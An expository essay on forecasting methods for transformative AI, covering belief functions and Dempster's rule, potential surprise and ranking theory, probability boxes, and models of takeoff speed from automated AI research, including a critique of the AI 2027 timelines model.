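Multiplying the masses makes sense only if the bodies of evidence can fail separately. Shafer's book requires them to be "entirely distinct". If a forecaster mistakenly combines the capability trends with themselves, there is no conflict, and the belief in EARLY rises from 0.30 to

1 − (1 − 0.30)² = 0.51.

The formula goes back to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who used it for two independent witnesses to the same event. The event lacks support only if both witnesses are unreliable. If one witness is quoted twice, the second factor of 0.70 should be 1, because a witness who was unreliable the first time is also unreliable the second time. Counting the capability trends five times would raise the belief in EARLY to 0.83. In the running example, even counting them twice would change the results after combination with the adoption evidence,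 raising the belief in EARLY from 0.18 to 0.34 and lowering the plausibility of LATE from 0.35 to 0.12.

AI forecasts often overlap like this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, summarizes several of them. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast estimated the computation needed to train a transformative system and arrived at a median of 2052. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast built on Cotra's estimates of the training requirements, added a model of growing research spending, and arrived at 2043. A reader who treats the two forecasts as independent evidence counts Cotra's estimates twice.

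A forecaster who knows what the sources share can work out the overlap. Suppose two forecasts both rely on one estimate of training requirements, which is 0.6 likely to be sound, and each adds a separate step that is 0.5 likely to be sound. Each forecast alone gives a belief of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 in arrival by 2040. Dempster's rule, applied as if the forecasts were independent, gives 0.51, but the correct value is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.45. With ten such forecasts, the same use of the rule gives 0.97, although the correct value can't exceed 0.6 for any number of forecasts.

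Shafer proposed the same general remedy in a 1984 paper, which was to re-sort dependent items of evidence into independent ones. For timelines, this means listing bodies of evidence, such as training requirements or adoption history, rather than forecasters. Finished forecasts are particularly unsuitable because each already draws on most of the available evidence. Combining the three forecasters' probabilities with Dempster's rule gives about 0.05 for EARLY, 0.28 for MIDDLE and 0.67 for LATE. This is almost exactly forecaster three's forecast, because the views of forecasters one and two nearly cancel out.

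Cautious rules can combine sources whose overlap is unknown without adding more support than the evidence justifies. Under such a rule, combining the capability trends with themselves leaves the belief in EARLY at 0.30. The drawback is that two independent, equally reliable witnesses also count for no more than one.

Critics have complained that the theory has no test for independence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld wrote that Bayesian theory at least supplies machinery for deciding whether data are independent. Shafer replies that this machinery works only after someone has judged intuitively what depends on what, so Bayesians need the same intuition. That seems right, but a Bayesian who wants to use a second forecast has to write down how probable it was given the first, and may notice any overlap between the two while doing so. Someone using Dempster's rule can easily multiply the masses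 without considering whether the forecasts overlap.

### Zadeh's paradox

The best-known objection to the rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, who discusses it in *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* (Zadeh, 1986). The original example involves two doctors and a patient, but it works equally well with timelines. Suppose one expert puts a mass of 0.99 on EARLY and 0.01 on MIDDLE, while the other puts 0.99 on LATE and 0.01 on MIDDLE. The two experts' sets overlap only when both are MIDDLE, and the product of those masses is 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict, which Dempster's rule discards. The rule then divides by 0.0001, which gives MIDDLE a belief of 1 even though both experts thought it very unlikely.

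The rule can give an odd result even without strong conflict. If both experts put 0.99 on EARLY, while one puts 0.01 on MIDDLE and the other puts 0.01 on LATE, the rule makes EARLY certain.

One reply is that the result follows from what the experts put in. The first expert ruled out LATE completely by giving it no mass, and the second did the same with EARLY. If both are right, only MIDDLE is left. Multiplying the two sets of numbers together using Bayes' rule gives the same answer. On this view, the mistake was to allow zeros. If each expert moves 0.001 from their favourite outcome to the one they had ruled out, the combined belief in MIDDLE falls from 1 to about 0.05. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but the danger remains in practice, because many of the curves fitted to AI researchers' survey answers are practically 0 or 1 in a given year.

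Discounting, which Shafer included in his 1976 book, deals with the danger more systematically. If a source is reliable with probability r, discounting multiplies all its masses by r and adds the remaining 1 − r to the mass on Ω. With r at 0.99 for both experts, the combined masses are about 0.49 on EARLY, 0.49 on LATE and 0.015 on MIDDLE, so a 1% doubt about each expert is enough to remove the paradox. The result looks sensible, because it is far more likely that one expert is unreliable than that both have been right about a 1% chance. However, it is hard to estimate r for an expert on transformative AI, because so few of the relevant forecasts have resolved.

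Other rules keep the multiplication but treat the conflict differently. One assigns it all to Ω, which leaves the forecaster almost completely ignorant in Zadeh's example. Another assigns each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, which puts 0.98 on "EARLY or LATE". This fairly describes two experts who disagree when nobody knows which is right. Simple averaging of the masses gives 0.495 each to EARLY and LATE. However, these rules can't reinforce agreement and record disagreement quite as neatly as Dempster's rule when its conditions hold, and most of them give different answers if the sources are combined in a different order or grouping.

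### Smets's model

Smets leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set, without discarding any mass or dividing by 1 − K. In the running example, the beliefs are 0.15 for EARLY and 0.20 for MIDDLE, with 0.15 on the empty set. Combining the opinions of Zadeh's experts this way puts 0.9999 on the empty set, which is a clear warning not to use the result.

Mass on the empty set can mean that the sources contradict each other, or that the truth is an outcome nobody listed. Smets calls the second possibility the open-world assumption. It can't apply to EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE, which together cover every date and "never". It could matter a lot for a list of technical routes to transformative AI, since the route that succeeds may be one nobody has thought of. The forecaster can't tell which explanation is right from the number alone, and still has to look at the sources.

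Conflict is also a poor measure of how much people disagree. Two people who both held forecaster two's probabilities would produce a conflict of 0.635 despite agreeing completely, because the rule treats their probabilities as separate evidence that could point to different outcomes. Conflict also grows as sources are added. A value of 0.6 would be alarming from two bodies of evidence that each leave most of their mass uncommitted, but might not be from twenty.

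Smets separates holding beliefs from acting on them. Belief functions represent what a person believes, and when the person has to decide, they convert the masses into ordinary probabilities. These are called pignistic probabilities, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. The method is to divide the mass on each set equally among its outcomes:

BetP(ω) = [Σ m(A) ÷ (number of outcomes in A), over all A containing ω] ÷ (1 − m(∅)),

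where m(∅) is any mass on the empty set. In the running example, EARLY receives its own 0.18, half of the 0.24 on "EARLY or MIDDLE" and a third of the 0.18 on all outcomes, which makes 0.35. MIDDLE gets 0.50 and LATE 0.15.

These pignistic probabilities depend on how finely the forecaster divides the future. If the forecaster splits LATE into "2041 to 2060" and "after 2060 or never", its total probability rises from 0.15 to 0.21 and that of MIDDLE falls to 0.46, though the evidence is the same. The beliefs and plausibilities don't change. Spreading probability evenly over dates or over speeds causes the same problem, but here it arises only when making a decision. Anyone who publishes pignistic probabilities should therefore publish the masses as well.

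### A precedent in climate science

Climate scientists have used belief functions for a forecast that, like AI timelines, looks decades ahead, depends on what people decide to do, and draws on experts whose probability distributions disagree. The main example is the work of Elmar Kriegler and Hermann Held at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *Climate Projections for the 21st Century Using Random Sets* (Kriegler and Held, 2003), a conference paper, set out the approach and a first set of results. The later journal paper is *Utilizing belief functions for the estimation of future climate change* (Kriegler and Held, 2005).

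One of the main unknowns was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Several groups had published probability distributions for it. Kriegler and Held took the lowest and highest published value at each of five percentiles, drew a band between them, and converted the band into masses on ranges of sensitivity. They did the same for the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles of pollution). They had no probabilities they trusted for future emissions, so they put the whole mass on one wide range. They then ran every combination of ranges through a simple climate model.

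The result was very imprecise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had estimated warming of 1.8 to 6.6 °C between 1860 and 2100. According to the combined belief function, the probability of warming within that range could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the probability of more than 6.6 °C anywhere from 0 to 0.965.

Part of the imprecision came from assuming independence. In studies of the temperature record, high climate sensitivity tends to go with strong aerosol cooling, because a sensitive climate would have warmed more than it did unless something offset the warming. By treating the two as independent, Kriegler and Held gave too much weight to the combinations that produce extreme warming or hardly any. This error made their forecast too vague, unlike double counting, which makes a forecast too confident.

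Kriegler's doctoral thesis, *Imprecise Probability Analysis for Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2005), went further by comparing a climate model with twentieth-century temperatures. Updating with Dempster's rule raised the lower probability that climate sensitivity lies in the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C from 0.31 to 0.53. It almost ruled out values below 1.5 °C and left a small upper probability, 0.014, for values as high as 10 °C. But when Kriegler treated the same belief function as a credal set and updated every distribution in it, the bounds were too wide to be informative. The choice between these two ways of updating moved one end of an interval from 0.59 to 0.71 in the running example, but here it determined whether the forecaster could learn anything from a century of data. Kriegler used Dempster's rule, but said that whether this was reasonable needed close scrutiny.

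Even so, the thesis concluded that stabilizing carbon dioxide at 650 parts per million would certainly fail to keep warming below 2 °C, and that stabilizing it at 550 parts per million had only a negligible upper probability of success. Others have applied the theory to related problems. For example, Denœux's *Combining statistical and subjective evidence* combines measurements with expert opinion about rising sea levels.

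There seems to be no comparable work on AI timelines, at least among research preprints. A 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues assesses expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios, but not belief functions. Anyone trying belief functions would lack what Kriegler had, a physical model that most experts accept and a century of measurements to test it against. They could still ask experts for masses based on separate bodies of evidence, but nobody appears to have checked whether AI experts can do this consistently.

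## Ranking outcomes by how surprising they would be

Some forecasters will find the masses of a belief function as hard to choose as probabilities. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought they should instead consider how surprised they would be if an outcome happened. He called this measure potential surprise and introduced it in *Expectation in Economics* (1949), then set out its rules more fully in *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961). Earl and Littleboy (2014) write in *Potential Surprise and Choice* that the first book made Shackle a star among theorists of choice for a while. Interest had faded by the early 1960s. Zappia (2014), in *Non-Bayesian decision theory ahead of its time*, attributes this partly to Shackle's failure to work with the critics who liked the theory.

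### Decisions that nobody can repeat

Shackle thought probability suited events that come in long series, such as rolls of a die or the claims an insurer pays. A firm deciding whether to launch a new product has no such series. Its decision also changes the situation it was based on, because competitors respond, other firms respond to them, and some of the possibilities the firm was weighing disappear while new ones arise. Shackle called such decisions crucial experiments because nobody can make them twice in the same circumstances.

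*Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) gives the example of the British government in early 2020, which had scientists model the spread of COVID-19 before it imposed a strict quarantine. When it acted about two weeks later, it could no longer contain the outbreak with little harm. Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week sooner would have saved 23,000 lives. An AI company that lets anyone download a powerful model makes a similar decision, since it can't recall the copies.

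However, probability can still be useful for a unique decision. The three forecasters in the running example all gave credences for an event that can happen only once. Derbyshire accepts that people can do this, but replies that such credences reflect what a forecaster knows now, while the worst surprises come from what the forecaster doesn't know. This is a better argument than the one from uniqueness, because probabilities have to add up to 1 over every possible outcome, including any that nobody has thought of.

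### The rules of potential surprise

Let y(A) be a person's surprise at A. It is 0 if nothing seems to stand in the way of A, and it reaches its maximum, here 1, if A seems impossible. To find the value, the person imagines that A has happened while they still see the world as they do today. The main rules are

y(A or B) = the smaller of y(A) and y(B),

belief in A = y(not A).

"A or B" is only as surprising as the less surprising of the two. On a complete list of outcomes, at least one must have zero surprise, because one of them is bound to happen, but several or all of them can. A claim and its denial can't both be surprising, and the theory represents an open mind about the claim by giving both zero surprise.

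A forecaster might see no obstacle to EARLY or MIDDLE but be mildly surprised by LATE, and so give them surprises of 0, 0 and 0.3. Arrival by 2040 then has zero surprise, and the belief in it is 0.3, which is the surprise of its denial, LATE. The belief in EARLY is 0, because its denial, "MIDDLE or LATE", has zero surprise. This forecaster leans slightly towards arrival by 2040 and has no view about whether it will come before or after 2030.

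Dividing the future more finely doesn't change these answers. If the forecaster splits LATE into "2041 to 2060", with a surprise of 0.3, and "after 2060 or never", with 0.5, the surprise at LATE is still the smaller number, 0.3. By contrast, someone who spread probability evenly over the list would give arrival by 2040 a probability of 2/3 before the split and 1/2 after it. The forecaster can also use the rule to check their numbers for consistency. If they gave both parts of LATE a surprise of 0.5, they would have to change either those numbers or the original 0.3.

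### Outcomes that nobody imagined

An event can surprise people because they had considered it and thought it nearly impossible, or because it had never occurred to them. In Shackle's theory, an outcome that someone has considered and rejected has a high degree of surprise. An outcome that nobody has imagined has no degree of surprise of its own, and belongs to what Shackle called the residual hypothesis, which covers everything missing from the list of imagined outcomes.

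Most of the AI results that surprised forecasters did so because the forecasters had overestimated the obstacles, not because they had failed to imagine the outcome. Researchers had asked them directly about an Olympiad gold medal and a Millennium Prize problem. A useful review would list the obstacles they expected and find out which ones turned out to be weak. Surveys can't measure failures of imagination in the same way, because researchers can't ask about an outcome that nobody has thought of.

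The residual, like Smets's open-world assumption, matters for a list of technical routes to transformative AI but not for EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.5 to enlarging present systems, 0.3 to a new learning algorithm, 0.1 to simulating a human brain and 0.1 to anything else. If someone then proposes another route that deserves 0.2, the 0.1 for "anything else" does not cover it, so the forecaster has to lower the probabilities of the named routes without having learned anything against them.

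Derbyshire thinks this will happen often, because people tend to give catch-all categories too little probability. Someone asked for the chance of being late tomorrow may give a lower figure than the sum of their figures for oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting a friend on the way. Bayes' rule can't add a missing outcome to the list either. A person who believes an urn holds only red and black balls and then draws a yellow one must start again with a new list and new probabilities.

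With potential surprise, the forecaster can give the new route a surprise of 0.2 and leave the numbers for the other routes alone. Derbyshire regards this as a key benefit of the theory. But belief in a named route depends on how surprising its rivals are, and "anything else" is one of them. If "anything else" has zero surprise, the forecaster can't have any belief that one of the named routes will succeed. If they had given it 0.4, their belief that one of the original routes would succeed was also 0.4, and it falls to 0.2 when the new route appears. The forecaster still has to judge how surprising an unknown route would be, although a mistake no longer distorts the surprise assigned to the known ones.

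*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) addresses the same concern by studying decision trees that grow in ways nobody can model fully in advance.

### Possibility theory and bounds on probability

Later researchers arrived at Shackle's rules from other directions. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed possibility theory from a suggestion by Zadeh, and their definition makes an event's possibility equal to 1 minus its potential surprise. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn explains in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (2017) that their "necessity" is the same as Shackle's belief in an event, which is how surprising it would be if the event did not happen.

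Possibility can also serve as an upper probability, and necessity as a lower one. The running example then becomes:

| | Surprise | Belief (necessity) | Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| MIDDLE | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| LATE | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Arrival by 2040 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

A ticket that pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2040 is a clear bargain below $30. No price makes a ticket on EARLY clearly a bargain or clearly too expensive. The three forecasters' credal set gives the same upper bound for LATE, but it also limits EARLY to between 0.05 and 0.50. Potential surprise can't reproduce all of these limits, because subtracting each outcome's upper probability from 1 would give surprises of 0.50 for EARLY, 0.65 for MIDDLE and 0.30 for LATE, and Shackle's rules require at least one outcome to have zero surprise.

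Surprise is also a special case of a belief function. A mass of 0.3 on "EARLY or MIDDLE" and 0.7 on all outcomes would produce the same table. This works because the sets are nested, one inside the other, which happens when all the evidence points in one direction. The sets used for capability trends in the previous section were also nested, and their masses correspond to surprises of 0 for EARLY, 0.3 for MIDDLE and 0.7 for LATE.

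But using Dempster's rule to combine those trends with the slow adoption of past technologies gave plausibilities of 0.59, 0.82 and 0.35. This breaks Shackle's rules, which require at least one outcome to be fully plausible. *Belief and Surprise* (2013) uses belief functions in general to represent surprise, and suggests that nested ones may be enough for highly specialized expertise in well-defined domains. Evidence about AI timelines conflicts too much to fit that description.

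### Revising ranks with new evidence

Shackle never worked out how to update degrees of surprise. He proposed that the surprise at "A and B" is the larger of two numbers, the surprise at A and the surprise at B given A, but didn't define the latter. Spohn's ranking theory does define it. In Spohn (2013), in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, each outcome has a rank κ, a whole number that shows how firmly a person disbelieves it. Rank 0 means no disbelief. A person believes a claim if its denial has a rank above 0, and the rank of "A or B" is again the smaller of the two. For conjunctions,

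κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A).

A forecaster adds ranks where they would multiply probabilities. To revise the ranks after an observation E, the forecaster adds each outcome's rank to the rank of E given that outcome. They then subtract the smallest sum from every sum, so that at least one outcome has rank 0.

Let EARLY and MIDDLE start at rank 0 and LATE at rank 1, and imagine that AI progress then stalls for two years. The forecaster would have found this very hard to believe if EARLY were true, slightly hard if MIDDLE were true, and not at all hard if LATE were true:

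| | Rank before | Rank of the stall given this outcome | Sum | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MIDDLE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LATE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster no longer believes that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, because LATE now has rank 0. They now also believe, with firmness 2, that it won't arrive by the end of 2030.

The smallest sum, 1, is how firmly the forecaster disbelieved in a stall before it happened. This agrees with Shackle's theorem that any news which lowers the surprise at an outcome must itself be somewhat surprising. At least one answer to any question must be unsurprising, and that answer can't weaken any of the forecaster's beliefs. For a person who follows these rules, no question can therefore remove a belief under every possible answer, whereas a credal set can dilate under every possible answer.

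Evidence can also be more or less trustworthy. If the forecaster starts again from the original ranks and hears a rumour that EARLY is false, they might raise EARLY only to rank 1, whereas a detailed technical report might justify rank 4. The ranks of MIDDLE and LATE stay the same in both cases. Later evidence can reverse either change, because any finite rank can be revised. Shackle allowed real possibilities to have the maximum degree of surprise, and Spohn objects that no evidence could then make them believable again. A lower probability of 0 in a credal set has much the same problem.

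### What the numbers leave out

It isn't clear what a surprise of 0.3 means. Derbyshire uses a scale from 0 to 10, and two people who feel equally surprised could choose different numbers on it. Shackle thought people could measure surprise by counting the smallest differences they could feel. Spohn considers this rudimentary and thinks the numbers only put outcomes in order. If so, the upper bound of 0.7 for LATE has no basis, since a surprise of 0.1 would have given the same order but a bound of 0.9. The forecaster can justify 0.3 by judging that a $100 ticket on LATE could be worth at most $70, but they are then stating an upper probability.

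Ranks are easier to defend, because Matthias Hild and Spohn showed how to work them out from what a person believes after various changes in the evidence. Roughly, if one report would make someone give up a belief, and it would take two independent reports of the same strength to make them give up another, they hold the second belief twice as firmly. This method fixes the ranks except for the choice of unit, but it doesn't show whether one person's rank of 2 equals another's, so averaging experts' ranks in a survey would mean very little.

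Potential surprise also doesn't account for small reasons that add up. When one marble is drawn from an urn of ninety numbered marbles, each marble must have zero surprise. If each had 0.1, the surprise at some marble being drawn would also be 0.1, which makes no sense. The degree of belief that marble 17 won't come out is therefore 0, even though the probability that it won't is 89/90.

The same thing happens with long chains of events. The forecast of a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043 came from ten necessary steps with an average probability of about 58%. If each step had a 58% chance, success at any one of them would not be surprising, so success at all ten would have zero surprise under Shackle's rule and rank 0 under Spohn's, even though its probability would be 0.4%.

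Spohn's theory partly answers this objection. If success at each of ten independent steps had rank 1, success at all of them would have rank 10, whereas Shackle's rule would make all ten together no more surprising than a single step. But doubts too weak to reach rank 1 still add nothing to the total. Spohn also sees no reasonable way to handle statistical data with ranks, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use benchmark results.

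The other common complaint is that surprise is too coarse for weighing gains against losses. Shackle thought a person's attention settles on two outcomes for each option, and he didn't want people to add up the value of every outcome. The focus gain is the good outcome that stands out most when its size and potential surprise are considered together, and the focus loss is the bad outcome that stands out most. Derbyshire describes an entrepreneur considering a $5,000 investment whose focus gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4 out of 10, and whose focus loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3. The entrepreneur then compares this pair with the pairs for other investments.

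Shackle's theory rates two options as equally good if they have the same most striking gain and loss, even if one of them is better in every less striking outcome. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow discussed the theory with Shackle in the 1950s, and *Shackle versus Savage* argues that he could have made it a better rival to standard decision theory if he had understood their criticisms and developed their suggestions. Comparing a loss of lives with a loss of income is harder still, and Shackle never dealt directly with such choices. Derbyshire thinks a focus on extremes might have led Britain to impose a quarantine immediately, but a deep recession was also a striking loss.

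Giang and Shenoy later gave ranks their own decision theory in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013). Spohn illustrates it with an academic who must choose between a new post, which becomes permanent only if things go well, and a chance of promotion in their present job. Under the theory, the academic should take the new post if their confidence in succeeding there is greater than their confidence in getting the promotion or the promotion's value on the same scale, whichever is smaller. With a confidence of 2 in the new post and 3 in the promotion, they should move if the promotion's value is 1 and stay if it is 4. If the value is 1, they should still move even if their confidence in the promotion rises from 3 to 10. Spohn thinks the advice is plausible in this case but grants that it may look quite implausible in others.

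### Surprise as a basis for scenarios

Scenario planners have less need for fine trade-offs, because they are trying to find out what could happen. Derbyshire (2017) argues in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that Shackle's work can supply some of the theory that planners' practical methods lack. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell used scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s to explore the best and worst conditions it might face. In private letters, Shackle described Shell's method as the practical form of potential surprise theory.

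In the modern version, planners choose two uncertain factors, pick two opposite extremes for each, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. For transformative AI, the factors might be the date of arrival and the speed at which businesses adopt the technology. One scenario would combine early arrival with slow adoption, which a forecast of the date alone would leave out. To set the extremes, planners could ask experts how late arrival could be before it surprised them, and what would have to happen to delay it that long.

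*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which participants gave more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for values that were extreme but still probable. The trial didn't directly test Shackle's theory, and it measured how wide people's ranges were, not how accurate they were. Still, planners who want to know how late transformative AI could arrive may get less extreme dates if they ask experts only for probable ones.

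## Representing takeoff speed when the models are disputed

Two experts who expect transformative AI in the same year may disagree about whether AI will take months or decades to go from doing its developers' programming to far surpassing people. Takeoff speed is harder to forecast than an arrival date because takeoff's start and end are both in the future, and nobody has observed the process between them. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wrote that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

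### Where takeoff starts and ends

Bostrom measures takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI, which is hard to date because AI surpasses people at different tasks in different years. Christiano avoids this problem by looking only at economic output. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, and fast if it doesn't. If output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, takeoff is slow, because output more than doubles over the four years without doubling in any one of them. If it grows by 3%, 5%, 10% and then 100%, takeoff is fast, because output doubles in the last year before any four-year doubling is complete.

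The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading developer's whole programming staff, to superintelligence. It counts an AI as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland gave a median of two years for this takeoff and an 80th percentile of about ten years.

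Readers can't work out the median length of a takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland's median was about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. For example, if there are three equally likely futures in which the automated coder arrives in 2028, 2032 and 2040, and expert-level AI follows 1, 10 and 1 years later, respectively, then the median dates are 2032 and 2041, nine years apart, but the median gap is one year.

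### The feedback loop

In most models of a software-driven takeoff, better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but further gains get harder because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked which effect would be stronger if AI did all the research and the stock of computer chips stayed fixed.

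*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a common equation from the economics of innovation. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ,

where A is the level of software, E is research effort, λ is how strongly extra effort speeds up research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, the simplest assumption is that E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

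The ratio λ/β is r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort when effort is growing steadily. If β is 1, each doubling of software takes

q = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of 6 months, n doublings take 6(1 − q^n)/(1 − q) months, or 6n months if r is exactly 1. Ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold, take about 12 months if r is 2, 35 months if it is 1.2, 60 months if it is 1 and 121 months if it is 0.8. Moving r from 0.8 to 1.2 therefore shortens a ten-year takeoff to three years.

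This calculation assumes that research never runs short of computing power, that research effort is proportional to the software level, and that β is 1. In the version Lifland describes, research effort adds up over time, so λ is 1 and β is 1/r rather than 1. Progress still accelerates when r is above 1, but with r at 2, ten doublings take 20 months instead of 12. Putting a value of r from one model into another's formula may therefore give the wrong takeoff speed.

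Progress can also be fast without accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that, in its simplest model, more productive research speeds up AI progress without affecting whether improvements amplify one another. In the example, shortening the first doubling to 3 months would halve every total, but with r at 0.8 each doubling would still take longer than the last. The paper also shows that when companies share improvements, the field can be self-amplifying even if no single company is.

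To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, which they measure by the number of human researchers. In image recognition, one of their examples, the efficiency of running the best systems doubled about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. If, hypothetically, research effort had doubled every 20 months, r would be 20/15, or about 1.3. From several kinds of evidence, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

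But researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year. If the extra computing power accounted for half the improvement in the example, the r for research effort alone would be about 0.67, and takeoff would slow down instead of accelerating. Eth and Davidson recognise that a fixed supply of chips could prevent an explosion, though they think more efficient experiments might get around this limit. A forecaster's estimate of r therefore depends partly on which model they use to interpret past progress.

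### Bounds on one distribution

Forecasters usually deal with uncertainty about r by simulation. They choose a probability distribution, draw thousands of values from it, calculate a takeoff for each and combine the results. Suppose a forecaster uses a bell curve with a median of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. In the simplified model, this gives a 63% chance of ten doublings within five years. Running more simulations makes the 63% more exact, but it provides no reason to centre the curve on 1.1.

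The AI Futures Project has used very different values. In the model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. By December, the group had rebuilt the model, and the median figure was 1.2. In the simplified formula, these figures correspond to an r of about 1.5 and 0.74. The comparison is rough because the December figure counts only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The full model also includes growing computing power, which makes takeoff faster than 1.2 suggests.

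A forecaster with no good reason to choose between these values could let the median of the bell curve be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5. For every value of r, there is then a lowest and a highest probability that the true r is below it. The two curves that join these bounds make a probability box, which contains every distribution whose cumulative curve stays between them. A higher r always means a faster takeoff in this model, so the bounds on r translate directly into bounds on time:

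| Ten doublings take at most | Requires r of at least | Single distribution | Probability box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 months | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.84 |
| 60 months | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
| 121 months | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.43 to 0.99 |

A probability box is a kind of credal set that works well for questions about deadlines but badly for questions about a period between two dates. The box allows the probability that ten doublings take between 35 and 60 months to be anything from 0 to almost 0.9, because it includes every distribution that fits between its bounds. The bell curves used to build it give only 0.11 to 0.26. As with other credal sets, forecasters should keep the original distributions as well as the bounds.

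The bounds can also be too narrow. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* used simulations that included an estimate of how far software could improve before reaching its physical limits. They based this estimate on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the brain AI could become. One of them agreed in a comment on the work that the real uncertainty was much larger than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

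### Models that disagree about the mechanism

However wide the range for r, it can't make up for a mechanism that the model leaves out. Two changes to the simplified model illustrate this. One assumes that no doubling can take less than three months, because developers need time to train each new system. The other assumes that research effort stops growing at 16 times its starting level, because there are no more computers on which to run experiments. The first doubling still takes 6 months, and the table gives the number of months for ten:

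| r | Basic loop | Three-month minimum | Effort stops at 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 33 | 59 |
| 1.2 | 35 | 38 | 355 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 569 |
| 0.8 | 121 | 121 | 915 |

With r at 2, the limit on effort makes takeoff about as slow as in the basic loop with r at 1. The limit is deliberately severe, since developers would presumably keep buying chips, but researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for computing power. Its baseline model found substitution easy, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. An alternative model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, found that almost no substitution was possible. Averaging the two estimates would produce a moderate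 bottleneck that neither model supports.

Other models divide up the problem differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates advances that make AI cheaper to run from those that let it take over tasks only people could do before. In this model the tasks complement one another, so cheaper AI helps less if people still have to do some of them. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its conditions for an explosion do not predict whether one would happen with real chip supplies.

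Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the basic loop and the version in which effort stops growing, and uses the bell curve with a median r of 1.1 for both. The chance of ten doublings within five years is 0.63 in the basic loop and less than 0.01 in the other, which averages about 0.32. A second forecaster who was sure of the basic loop but thought the median r was 0.86 would also say 0.32. The first would learn more from finding out whether extra researchers speed up progress when the supply of chips stays the same, and the second from measuring r more carefully. Publishing each model's result separately shows which evidence each forecaster needs.

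Inputs can matter a great deal too. Davidson's 2023 model divided AI research into many tasks and calculated how automating them would speed up progress. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and putting the new data into the same model moves its date for AGI from the early 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s. However, these data bear on when AGI arrives, and nobody has comparable data on research after AI has fully automated it.

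### The critique of the AI 2027 model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* clearly shows how much a forecast can depend on its structure. One version extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, had found that this horizon was growing exponentially. The forecasters also considered a faster curve, on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

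In 2025 the computational physicist titotal worked out what this curve implied. The curve follows the same formula as the simplified takeoff model, with q equal to 0.9. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The forecast therefore has AI completing tasks of unlimited length in under four years, however short its starting horizon. When someone ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

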